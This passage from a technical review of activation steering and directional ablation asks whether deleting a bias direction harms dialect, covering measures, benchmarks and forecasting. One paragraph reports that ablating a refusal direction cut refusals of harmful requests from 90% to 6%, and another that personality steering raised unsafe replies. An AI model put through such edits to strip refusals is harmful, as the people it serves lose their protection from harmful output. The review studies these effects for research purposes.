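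Without any edit, 89% of the characters in Qwen's replies to Chinese prompts were Chinese. Removing the language direction at an early or middle layer left this figure unchanged. Removing it at the last layer lowered the figure to 17.6%, and the replies shifted towards English. In Llama-3.2-1B, removal at the last layer lowered the figure from 93.4% to 26%. Both models still wrote some Chinese, and removing the Spanish direction reduced Spanish output less. Srivastav concludes that models store language partly redundantly, in several directions.

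*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-number example to show how an attribute can survive the removal of a direction that encodes it. Suppose a model stores an attribute y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first number. Ablating the probe's direction gives (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. Jiang found this in small models trained on simple tasks. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, a refitted probe was still 100% accurate after the ablation, although the model's own accuracy fell by close to a third. An edit can therefore change a model's output without deleting the information, and the model may have needed the information even if its output stays the same.

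The result depends on which direction is removed. In the same example, the difference between the average activations for y = 1 and y = 0 is (1, 1), and removing that direction deletes both copies. More generally, if two groups have identical average activations, no linear probe can tell them apart better than chance. Ablating the exact difference between the averages makes them identical for the texts used to compute it, whereas ablating a probe's direction may not. This guarantee doesn't cover new texts, curved representations or later layers. It also fails if the developer adjusts the direction, as the hiring study does by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

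A more thorough remedy is to remove a probe's direction, train a new probe, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. In two pretrained models, deleting all the directions found this way reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89%, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by under 3%. Each additional direction may also overlap with attributes the developer wants to keep. Jiang allowed up to 256 directions in models with 768 numbers per activation. Even 256 random directions would together contain, on average, a third of the squared length of any other direction. Removing a feature completely can therefore conflict with keeping side effects small, although edits that hold a second reading fixed can reduce this conflict.

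Attributes seem to vary in how many directions they occupy. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, ablated the directions of two language-specific latents at a time in Llama 3.1 8B. For languages such as Portuguese and German, this made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected its predictions in other languages. Ablating the two English directions did almost nothing, possibly because information about English is mixed with general concepts across many latents. African American English shares most of its vocabulary with other varieties of English, so it may be closer to the English case, but this experiment did not include dialects.

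Later layers can also restore what an edit removes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tries to prevent this by removing the same direction at all 80 layers of a model. The unwanted behaviour it studies fell from 21 to 9 of 50 replies in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, so something other than that direction still produced it. Further training can also bring a behaviour back. Glass and colleagues edited the weights of five models to remove a refusal direction, and the average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. The rate rose to 61% after ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset with about 0.1% refusals, although the training had reversed less than 1% of the edit.

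The same redundancy could protect attributes the developer wants to keep. If a bias edit lowers the dialect reading in one direction, later layers may recover the dialect from other directions, though perhaps not fully. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased the direction for an object's spatial extent, then tested whether probes could still read spatial extent and redshift. Spatial extent was almost fully readable again within one attention step. The probe's score for redshift, which the edit was not meant to change, recovered only partly. It was 0.105 lower soon after the edit and still 0.054 lower at the end of the encoder, compared with 0.011 for a control edit.

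## How entanglement is measured

Researchers can look for entanglement in the unedited model by comparing the directions or latents of different attributes. They can also make the edit and record what happens to the attributes they wanted to keep. Comparing directions takes much less compute, but researchers can only observe side effects in the output by making the edit.

### Measures taken without an edit

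The simplest measure is the cosine between two attributes' directions. It shows how much ablating one direction shifts the reading along the other, but not whether later layers use that reading.

Some overlaps arise only because texts of all kinds vary a lot along the same axis. Suppose two attributes have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, and all of the positive part comes from the first coordinate. If activations have a standard deviation of 4/3 along that coordinate and 1 along the other, dividing by these values turns the directions into (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.6), which are at right angles. This is the whitened cosine. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, define it as

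cos(Σ^(−1/2)u, Σ^(−1/2)f)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of activations on unedited text, blended with a multiple of the identity matrix. Using the full matrix also corrects for coordinates that vary together.

Ablating one direction can shift the reading on another even when their whitened cosine is zero. In the example, the shift is 0.28 per unit. Both cosines are also symmetric, but editing bias may affect dialect differently than editing dialect affects bias. Ong and colleagues found some pairs of behaviours in which the two effects had opposite signs.

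Other measures compare latents with labelled texts. The mean correlation coefficient takes the latent whose strength correlates best with each attribute's labels, then averages those correlations. If they are 0.9 for dialect, 0.7 for register and 0.5 for group, the score is 0.7. A score of 1 means that every attribute has a latent that correlates perfectly with its labels. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, computed this score on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They generated the sentences from an artificial grammar so that they could control how strongly two attributes were correlated. When they used probes instead of latents, the score stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 in the training sentences and fell at higher correlations.

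One latent can be the best match for two attributes, so a high score does not show that the attributes are separate. For example, if nearly all the dialect texts in a sample are casual, the same latent may track both dialect and register.

The disentanglement score is designed to detect this. Researchers train classifiers to predict each attribute from the latents and record how much each latent contributes. If a latent's importance is divided among K attributes in shares r₁ to r_K that add up to 1, its disentanglement is

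D = 1 + Σ r_j log_K r_j

With four attributes, a latent scores 1 if it matters only for dialect, 0.5 if it matters equally for dialect and register, and 0 if it matters equally for all four. The completeness score applies the same formula to one attribute's shares across all the latents. If dialect depends equally on 10 of 100 latents, its completeness is 1 − log₁₀₀ 10 = 0.5.

The autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues tested scored high on disentanglement and low on completeness. Most latents tracked a single attribute, but a probe generally needed about ten latents before its accuracy levelled off. Low completeness is a sign of the splitting described earlier. Steering the latents still affected other attributes, as the next section describes, even though high disentanglement seems to imply that deleting a latent will spare them.

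### Why association does not determine the effect of an edit

Guo and colleagues prove that scores based only on activations and outputs generally cannot determine what an edit will do. Suppose every text in a sample has an activation whose second number is 1, such as (2, 1) or (5, 1). One model outputs the first number. Another outputs the first number plus ten times the amount by which the second exceeds 1. The two models give identical outputs on every text in the sample, so every correlation, probe and group average is also identical. But setting the second number to zero leaves the first model's output unchanged and lowers the other's by 10.

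The theorem generalises this example. If an edit moves activations, on average, in a direction along which the observed activations do not vary, the data are compatible with a first-order effect of any size and either sign. The first-order effect is the effect predicted from the slope of the model's response at the unedited activation. The theorem assumes that we know nothing about how the model responds beyond what the data show.

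In Guo and colleagues' experiments, almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation, partly because the groups of prompts were small. Eleven prompts can vary in at most ten dimensions. A developer with thousands of cover letters would cover more of the space. With access to the model, the developer can also get the missing slope from its gradients, using one backward pass per prompt.

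Even when the data do cover an edit, a probe can predict its effect wrongly. Guo and colleagues divide the error into three parts:

- The model's response may be curved, so that the slope fitted across prompts differs from the slope at each prompt.
- The latent may vary together with other parts of the activation that the edit leaves alone.
- The edit may be largest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive to it.

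The two-number activation (y, y) from the previous section shows how correlated parts can cause an error. If the model uses only the second number, a probe on the first predicts an effect of 1 per unit, but editing the first number does nothing. The opposite error occurred for about a third of the selected latents in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, where the probe predicted almost no effect from zeroing the latent but the gradients showed one. Almost all of these latents never fired on the last token, the only token the probe read.

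Across four models, the median first-order effect of steering was only 3 to 5% of what the probe implied. In the earlier example about Turkey, ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the answer. Gradients predicted the effects of small steering edits almost perfectly. But for edits at five times a latent's highest observed strength, the gradient prediction was off by more than half the size of the predicted effect for most latents, so strong edits still need testing.

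### The matrix of effects

Researchers can record the effects of edits in a matrix with one row for each edited attribute and one column for each measured attribute. The diagonal holds the intended effects, and the other cells hold the side effects. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Edited attribute | Effect on bias | Effect on dialect | Effect on register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
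| Dialect | −0.9 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Register | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

Mueller and colleagues define two scores on such a matrix. Selectivity is an edit's effect on its target divided by the sum of its effects on the other attributes, ignoring signs. For the bias edit, this is 1.2/(0.3 + 0.5) = 1.5. If we kept the signs, the two side effects would partly cancel and the score would rise to 6.

Independence uses a column instead of a row. It divides the effect of an attribute's own edit by the sum of the other edits' effects on that attribute. It is 1.5/(0.3 + 0.3) = 2.5 for dialect and 1.2/(0.9 + 0.3) = 1 for bias. A developer planning only a bias edit needs the bias row, while one planning several edits can use the dialect column to see how much they all affect dialect.

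Selectivity does not show which attributes changed or how large the effects were, so an edit with effects a hundred times smaller can have the same score. It also depends on how many attributes the researchers measure. Adding a fourth column with an effect of 0.4 would lower the bias edit's selectivity from 1.5 to 1, even though the edit is the same.

Measurement error also lowers the score, because errors cannot cancel when their signs are ignored. Suppose an edit has an effect of 1.2 on its target and no effect on ten other attributes, each measured with a typical error of 0.05. The absolute values of the ten errors add up to about 0.4 on average, so the edit scores about 3 even though it has no side effects. Publishing the whole row with error bars is therefore better than publishing the ratio alone.

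*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses a different summary, the average squared change in the readings of the other attributes. For example, changes of 0.3 and −0.5 give (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. Squaring gives the largest change the most weight. The readings come from the edited layer, so the measure shows whether the edit shifts them but not whether it changes the model's output.

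The matrix by Mueller and colleagues records effects measured closer to the model's output. They raised the best-matching latent for each attribute to five times its highest strength in the training data, added back the reconstruction error, and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every attribute. They did not count changes in other values of the same attribute, since making a sentence more like news necessarily makes it less like fantasy. However, the last layer is only a proxy for the text the model writes.

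Ong and colleagues measured entanglement in the models' replies. They steered three models along directions for behaviours such as conciseness and empathy, using five strengths and 96 prompts, and collected four replies to each prompt at each strength. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each cell of the matrix is the average slope of score against steering strength. The researchers multiplied this slope by the width of the range of strengths to get the total change in score. One matrix required about 128,000 replies.

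When Ong and colleagues built the matrix separately from two halves of the prompts, the results correlated at 0.73 to 0.86. The scores themselves are less certain. A second judge model largely agreed with the first, but in a blind check on 15 behaviours, one of the researchers agreed closely with the judge on only four. Developers should be especially careful when using a model to judge dialect, because even strong models have struggled to identify dialects. Speakers of the dialect should rate at least a sample of the texts.

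### The RAVEL benchmark

*RAVEL*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), is the best-known test of whether an edit can change one attribute and leave others unchanged. It covers facts about entities such as cities, occupations and Nobel laureates. A city's attributes, for example, include its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Researchers can test a feature for "continent" by running the model on a sentence about Tokyo and saving the feature's value. They then run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", replacing the feature's value with the saved one. If the model answers "Asia", the edit has changed the target attribute, continent. They make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes the new value. The isolation score is the share in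 which other attributes keep their original values, and the overall score is the average of the two.

An edit that changed no answers would score 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an overall score of 0.5. In the original tests on Llama2-7B, sparse autoencoders scored slightly below that, at 0.47 to 0.49. The best method, which trained a set of directions to score well on both cause and isolation, reached 0.60 on unfamiliar entities and 0.66 on unfamiliar prompts. For the country feature it found, isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so entanglement measured at one layer may not reflect the whole model.

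In RAVEL, no supervised method could fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, though language and continent were separable. The benchmark counts any change in another attribute as a failure, but some of these changes are reasonable. For example, if Paris were in Japan, its people might well speak Japanese. A similar problem would arise for dialect and social group, since one is evidence for the other.

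Researchers still used RAVEL widely in 2026, mainly to compare autoencoders. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.717 on Gemma-2-2B, with 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes using the cause and isolation scores as training objectives to find directions for language in Llama-3.1-8B. Jin and colleagues found that their penalty on similar latents cut the average cosine between neighbouring latents by more than two-thirds but left the RAVEL score about the same, so reducing the overlap did not make edits cleaner by this measure.

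In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) questioned what a good score means. They trained autoencoders whose latent directions had to stay close to random starting points, and these scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. The test uses a combination of latents selected by training, and a suitable combination may exist among tens of thousands of latents even if no single latent matches an attribute.

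The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because "close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8 with a latent's starting direction. At 0.8, a latent can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the starting one. Autoencoders with completely fixed random directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62, so learning the directions does help. Reports of RAVEL scores should include this stricter control.

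The overall score can also hide variation in the isolation score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), five runs on the same autoencoder with different random seeds gave overall scores with a standard deviation of only 0.001, while the cause scores had a standard deviation of 0.019. Because the overall score is the average of cause and isolation, isolation must have moved in the opposite direction by almost the same amount. Chanin calculates that the cause scores of two single runs need to differ by 0.075 before the difference is reliable. The isolation score, which matters most for side effects, probably needs a similar margin.

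Two other benchmarks seem closer to the cover-letter case. One measures whether ablating latents for gender makes a biased profession classifier less biased, and the other measures whether ablating latents for one profession leaves classifiers for other professions unaffected. Chanin found that autoencoders could score worse on both benchmarks with longer training, and advises against using either. The improvements that Jin and colleagues report on them are therefore weak evidence.

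### What a claim of no side effect requires

If the developer deletes the bias direction and finds no significant change in how often the model's letters use African American English, the edit may not have affected the dialect, or the test may have been too weak to detect a change. To tell which, the developer needs a control edit, a sensitive enough test, a definition of a negligible change, and a check that the letters are otherwise comparable.

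#### A random edit of equal size

Any edit to a model may change its writing somewhat, so the developer should compare the bias edit with random edits. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a control that ablated a random direction at all 80 layers. This changed the text of 42 of 50 replies, but the unwanted behaviour still appeared in 19, compared with 21 without an edit.

That control matched the lengths of the two directions, but the edits could still differ in size. Activations are usually almost at right angles to a random direction, so ablating a random direction may change them much less than ablating the bias direction does. A fairer control would move each activation in a random direction by the same distance as the bias edit.

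One random direction is not enough as a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that adding a random direction at two strengths lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, but they checked only six cells of their matrix. If the bias edit is compared with 19 random edits, the chance that it has the largest effect by luck alone is 1 in 20.

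#### A smallest detectable effect and a margin

The smallest detectable effect is the true change that a test would find significant 80% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives the usual formula as 2.8 times the standard error. Suppose the developer scores letters for dialect before and after the edit, and the change has a standard deviation of 0.5 across letters. With 100 letters, the standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so the test can reliably detect only changes of 0.14 or more. In Ong and colleagues' matrices, the smallest detectable effect was typically 0.10 to 0.12 points.

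The developer must also decide how large a change would matter. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) describes the standard procedure, an equivalence test. The developer sets a margin in advance, based on the intended use, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within it. The table shows the results for a margin of 0.10 and a measured change of −0.04 in every case.

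| Letters | Smallest detectable effect | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | −0.12 to 0.04 | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 0.07 | −0.08 to 0.00 | Negligible change |
| 1,600 | 0.035 | −0.06 to −0.02 | Real but negligible change |

A sample of 100 letters is too small to show a statistically significant change or to rule out one large enough to matter. With 1,600 letters, the change is significant but too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) similarly notes that even a trivial effect would be significant in a study with more than 11,000 paired trials.

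That paper reports the tightest margin its data support rather than one chosen beforehand. For the 100 letters, this would be 0.12. The figure is useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* cautions that a margin taken from the data only rules out larger effects and does not show that smaller ones are unimportant. The developer might instead ask speakers of the dialect how large a change they would notice, and set the margin before running the test.

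Directional ablation can shift different texts in opposite directions, so the developer should also test casual and formal letters in each dialect separately and report how much individual letters changed.

#### Length and fluency

An edit can change the length of a text, which then changes other measurements. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), strong steering towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. A letter nearly three times as long would probably contain more uses of habitual "be", even at the same rate. Counting uses per hundred words removes much of this problem. Ong and colleagues estimated that length explained at most 19% of the side effects they measured.

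To avoid mistaking a general loss of fluency for a side effect, Ong and colleagues limited steering to strengths that raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unedited model, by no more than 20%. They also excluded strengths that made the text too repetitive.

A perplexity limit can be misleading when dialect is one of the measured attributes. If the unedited model finds African American English harder to predict than Standard American English, an edit that removes the dialect could lower perplexity and pass the check, while an edit that makes the model write more of the dialect could fail even if the letters are fluent. The developer should compare perplexity within each dialect and have speakers read some of the letters.

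## Whether overlap predicts side effects

The third and fourth premises are that later layers use the shifted reading and that the output changes as a result. Two experiments bear on these premises. In both, researchers steered one attribute at a time and measured many others. Side effects were common, even between attributes that looked separate. The cosine between two directions predicted these side effects only weakly.

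### Latents that look separate

Mueller and colleagues generated about 382,000 sentences labeled by voice, tense, sentiment and topic. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active voice, present tense, positive sentiment and science. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, for such sentences. In some training sets, they made science sentences positive more often than chance to test whether the autoencoders would fail to separate sentiment from topic.

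Steering a latent changed the intended attribute, but it also changed unrelated ones. Mueller and colleagues had expected steering to be selective because most latents tracked a single attribute. They thought that if steering failed, it would be because a latent had too little effect on its own attribute. The table shows mean selectivity, which is the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on other attributes, at two levels of correlation between science and positive sentiment.

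| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Fixed number of active latents | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Every mean is below 1, so the combined side effects were typically larger than the intended effect. Some latents scored higher, with the most selective reaching 1.29.

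These scores make individual side effects look larger than they were, because they add up the changes in each value of an attribute. For a science latent, the total includes changes in two voices, two tenses and three sentiments, and a shift towards the passive counts twice because it is also a shift away from the active. If we divide the total evenly among the seven to nine values, a typical side effect was very roughly 15 to 50% of the intended effect, which is still large enough to matter for the cover letters.

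Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 did not consistently lower selectivity, so correlations in the autoencoder's training data are not the main cause. Because the language models stayed the same throughout, the experiment doesn't show whether correlations in a model's own training text lead to side effects.

Mueller and colleagues also checked two other explanations. The probes that measured the effects might have confused the attributes, but each was accurate on its own attribute and close to chance on the others. The researchers might also have chosen latents that detect an attribute rather than ones that control it. When they chose latents by gradient, the effects were larger but selectivity was slightly lower.

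A weaker edit on real text might have fewer side effects than such strong steering on artificial sentences. But the experiment shows that steering a latent can change several attributes even when every correlational test suggests the latent is specific to one.

### Why additive effects are not selective

Mueller and colleagues also raised two latents at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times their normal maximum. If the latents interacted, their joint effect would differ from the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect was almost identical to the sum, which explained 98 to 100% of its variance.

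Additive effects don't show that two latents are separate, because a latent's side effects can also add perfectly. Suppose raising a science latent increases the score for positive sentiment by 1, and raising a sentiment latent increases it by 3. If the effects add, raising both increases the score by 4. If the science latent were perfectly selective, it would add nothing to the score, and raising both would increase it by 3. The effects are additive in both cases, but the science latent has a side effect only in the first. The test for additivity would fail if raising both latents increased the score by 6, because each would then be strengthening the other's effect.

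Researchers sometimes argue that two mechanisms are independent because they occupy separate parts of a model or do not interact. Mueller and colleagues conclude that neither is enough to show independence, and that one has to change each mechanism and observe the output. Additivity is still useful in practice, because if the effects of ten edits add, a developer can test each edit separately and calculate the effect of any of the 45 pairs.

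### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues tested a much wider range of attributes on more realistic prompts, such as requests to fix code and complaints from angry customers. They steered only with directions that reliably changed the intended behaviour. This left 52 behaviours to steer in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. They measured the effects on all 67 behaviours, including those they could not steer.

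Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The largest was in Gemma-3-4B, where steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (unrequested suggestions and next steps) by 1.09 points. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only nine.

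Ong and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts these effects. They fitted a straight line relating the cosine of two directions to the measured side effect, then used it to predict the effects for a behaviour left out of the fit. They also tried variants of the cosine, including the whitened cosine.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
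| Variance explained by the cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variance explained by its best variant | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| Variance along the largest shared axis | 64% | 64% | 65% |

The cosine explained at most 19% of the variance, and the best variant 23%. Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the cosine predicts side effects, because the best variant differed between models. Whitening helped in the Gemma models, while the ordinary cosine was best in Qwen. A developer could not know which to use without first measuring the side effects that the cosine was supposed to predict.

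One reason for the poor fit is that side effects often depend on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite signs. Most of these opposite-sign pairs passed a stricter test: all 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 that could be tested in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen. Because the cosine is symmetric, it must give the wrong sign for one of the two effects in each opposite-sign pair.

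A common safety check is to compute the cosine between a steering direction and the direction for refusing requests, on the assumption that a low cosine means steering won't change refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this cosine and the measured effect on refusals in any of the three models. That result is also a reason to be cautious about treating a low cosine between the bias and dialect directions as evidence that a bias edit is safe.

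### From elaborate to terse

About 64% of the variation in the matrix lies along a single axis, from elaborate to terse writing. At the elaborate end, the model volunteers suggestions, gives examples and explains background. At the terse end, it gives short, punchy answers and does only what the user asked. Many of the hundreds of side effects are therefore partly the same general change in how much the model elaborates.

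Ong and colleagues considered whether this axis came from their scoring system, since a judge might give similar scores to similar behaviours. But the largest shared pattern in replies written without steering explained only 9 to 10% of the variation in scores, so most of the axis comes from steering. The axis also remained after they adjusted the scores for reply length.

An edit could change how formal a cover letter sounds in the same way. If deleting the bias direction made the letters terser, readers might also find them more or less formal, even if the model had no specific link between bias and formality. A developer who sees a change in formality should check whether the letters have become more or less elaborate in general.

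Between 43 and 50% of the significant side effects lay mostly outside the axis, and at least 80% kept their sign with the axis subtracted. In the Gemma models, the axis accounted for less than half of the effects on the main safety behaviours. A single measure of elaborateness would therefore miss many of the changes a developer might care about.

### How orthogonal directions can have a one-way side effect

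Two directions can be at right angles where the edit takes place and become entangled a few layers later. Suppose the bias direction is (1, 0) and the dialect direction is (0, 1), so their cosine is zero. The next layers multiply the activation by

W = [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]]

W keeps the first number (bias) and adds half of it to the second (dialect). Steering by one unit of bias adds (1, 0) at the edited layer, which W turns into (1, 0.5), so the later dialect reading rises by 0.5. Steering by one unit of dialect adds (0, 1), which W leaves unchanged, so the later bias reading stays the same.

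The same happens when we remove an attribute. The multiplication turns an activation of (2, 1) into (2, 2). If we first ablate the bias direction, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the multiplication leaves it unchanged, so the later dialect reading falls from 2 to 1. If we first ablate the dialect direction instead, the activation becomes (2, 0) and the multiplication turns it into (2, 1), so the later bias reading is still 2.

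Changing one number in W gives the two effects opposite signs, as with thoroughness and uncertainty. With W = [[1, −0.5], [0.5, 1]], adding bias raises the later dialect reading by 0.5, but adding dialect lowers the later bias reading by 0.5. Both matrices are linear, so the effects of several edits add up exactly. In the same way, the latents in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues could have additive effects without being selective.

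Real layers are not a single matrix, and their effect depends on the text. The example still shows why a side effect can occur even when the first premise is false. A developer also needs to know what later layers do with the direction that the edit changes.

### Forecasting side effects from unedited text

Ong and colleagues tried to predict side effects by estimating W from the model itself. They collected 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, only 1 to 2% of the number needed for a full matrix of effects. They recorded the activations at the layer where they would steer and again four or five layers later, then fitted the matrix W that best predicted the later activations from the earlier ones. At the later layer they trained a probe r for each behaviour. For a steering direction v, the predicted side effect is

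r·(Wv)

In the example, a bias edit has v = (1, 0), and the dialect probe is r = (0, 1). Since Wv = (1, 0.5), the predicted effect on dialect is 0.5. For the effect of a dialect edit on bias, v = (0, 1) and r = (1, 0), and the prediction is 0. Unlike the cosine, the prediction can differ between the two edits. For the attribute that might change, it also needs only a probe. This would be useful for dialect, where a developer may be able to train a probe without finding a direction that reliably makes the model write the dialect.

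In the tenth of cases where it predicted the largest effects, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The ordinary cosine was right 66 to 75% of the time in the cases where it predicted the largest effects, so the two methods did not clearly differ statistically. A large overlap is therefore a useful warning, even though overlap explains little of the variation across all pairs. The forecast had a clearer advantage in ranking side effects from most negative to most positive. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Measurement noise would limit even an ideal forecast to about 0.8 to 0.9.

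Neither method is good at finding the largest side effects. The forecast flagged only 18 to 23% of the largest tenth of measured effects, although it gave the right sign for at least 90% of those. The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is measured (34 to 49% of the variance) than on which is steered (5 to 15%), because some behaviours are sensitive to almost any edit. Before editing a model's bias, a developer could steer several unrelated attributes and see whether dialect or register tends to change.

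Most of the forecast's error seems to come from the probes. Ong and colleagues replaced the estimated shift Wv with the actual shift in activations after steering, which removes any error in W. The correlations with measured side effects were still only 0.27 to 0.45. This is evidence about the third premise, because even when researchers know exactly how an edit shifted the later readings, those readings only roughly predict the change in output.

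The correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70 when Ong and colleagues fitted the later directions to the measured effects of other edits instead of to scores on ordinary text. The later activations therefore contain much of the information needed to predict side effects, but probes trained to detect a behaviour capture it poorly. The improved method requires steering experiments, so it cannot predict side effects from unedited text alone. It would suit a developer who has already tested many edits on the same model and wants to predict the effects of another.

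Because W comes from unedited text, the limits that Guo and colleagues proved also apply to W, and it may be least reliable for unusual edits. W is also the same for every text, while a real model's response depends on the context.

### Evidence for small and predictable side effects

Overlap looks more useful in other experiments. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed steering directions for ten personality traits, such as nervous, careless and inventive, and used GPT-4.1-mini to score the replies from 0 to 100. These scores are easier to trust than many from model judges, because their correlation with the ratings of three human experts averaged 0.91 on a sample of 200 replies.

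The directions for nervous and careless had a cosine of 0.60. Steering strongly towards nervous raised the nervous score by 83.8 points (from 13.0 to 96.8) and the careless score by 15.4 points (from 2.8 to 18.2). The side effect was positive, as the cosine predicts, but only 18% as large as the main effect. This ratio depends on steering strength. At half the strength, the two scores rose by 32.6 and 7.7 points, so the side effect was 24% as large as the main effect.

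The direction for inventive had little overlap with either trait. Steering along it raised the inventive score by 25.1 points but changed the careless score by only 0.7 and the nervous score by −0.2. In these comparisons, larger overlaps came with larger side effects, which is consistent with the first two premises.

Feng and colleagues also steered towards inventive and nervous together. They measured a careless score of 11.2, which equals the original score plus the changes from steering towards each trait alone (2.8 + 0.7 + 7.7). This agrees with the additive effects in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, but here the effects appear in a model's written replies.

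In another test, Feng and colleagues steered towards outgoing at a constant strength and varied the amount of compassion. One unit of compassion changed agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6. Before any compassion was added, extraversion was already about 85 and agreeableness about 91, so neither had much room to rise. A side effect on a trait that is already near its maximum may not show up in the scores.

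These results conflict with the larger study less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues report a change of 15.4 points, which is 15% of the range from 0 to 100, and describe their side effects as small. Ong and colleagues describe theirs as substantial, although their median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points is only 7 to 8% of the range from 1 to 4. The studies differ mainly in the number of comparisons. Feng and colleagues examined a few pairs closely, too few to show how often the sign of a side effect depends on which trait is steered.

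Personality steering also affected behaviour outside the ten traits. Without steering, the model gave unsafe replies to 25.3% of harmful requests in a standard safety test. Steering towards inventive raised this to 29.8%, and steering towards consistent, its opposite, lowered it to 20.5%. Steering towards self-interested, which sounds more dangerous, raised it only to 25.9%, perhaps because safety training made the model resist that trait. Neither a trait's name nor its overlap with other traits would have predicted these changes, so developers should also test some abilities that seem unrelated to an edit.

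### Making the directions orthogonal

If overlap causes side effects, an obvious remedy is to remove it before steering. To make a bias direction u orthogonal to a dialect direction f, we subtract the part of u that lies along f:

u' = u − (u·f)f

Adding a multiple of u' then leaves the dialect reading at the edited layer unchanged but has a weaker effect on bias. If c is the cosine between u and f, u' has length √(1 − c²). After we rescale u' to length 1, each unit of steering moves the original bias reading by √(1 − c²) instead of 1.

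Editing along u' reduces the effect on the reading by 11% for casual and empathetic writing, which had a cosine of 0.46 in Llama-3.2-3B. The reduction is 34% for calm and dependable, two traits with a cosine of 0.75 in the study by Feng and colleagues. Pushing about 1.5 times as hard would restore the effect for the second pair, but it would also increase the edit's effects on anything else that u' changes. The effect on the output could shrink by more or less than the effect on the reading, because the part that u' leaves out may matter more or less to later layers than the part it keeps.

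According to Ong and colleagues, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) that making steering directions orthogonal does not remove interference between behaviours. This happens in the earlier example, where the bias and dialect directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are already orthogonal. The procedure changes nothing, so bias still affects dialect in later layers.

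In that example, the edit with no later side effect overlaps with dialect. Multiplying (1, −0.5) by W gives (1, 0), so steering along this direction changes the later bias reading but not the later dialect reading. Its cosine with the dialect direction is −0.45. Making it orthogonal to dialect would turn it back into (1, 0) and restore the side effect. A developer who wants to protect the output therefore needs to choose the edit by its effect on later layers, and that edit may not be orthogonal at the layer where it is made.

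*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) projects the directions for five personality traits onto a few orthogonal axes, which reduces noise and keeps more than 95% of the structure that the traits share. The trait directions can still overlap even though the axes are orthogonal, so the projection is not a test of what happens when researchers remove the overlap.

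Jin and colleagues tested a penalty on similar latents, which reduced overlap but did not make edits cleaner on the RAVEL benchmark. This is consistent with the finding on personality traits. Reducing overlap may still help where later layers preserve the relevant directions, but the output needs testing even then.

### Whether the results apply to removal

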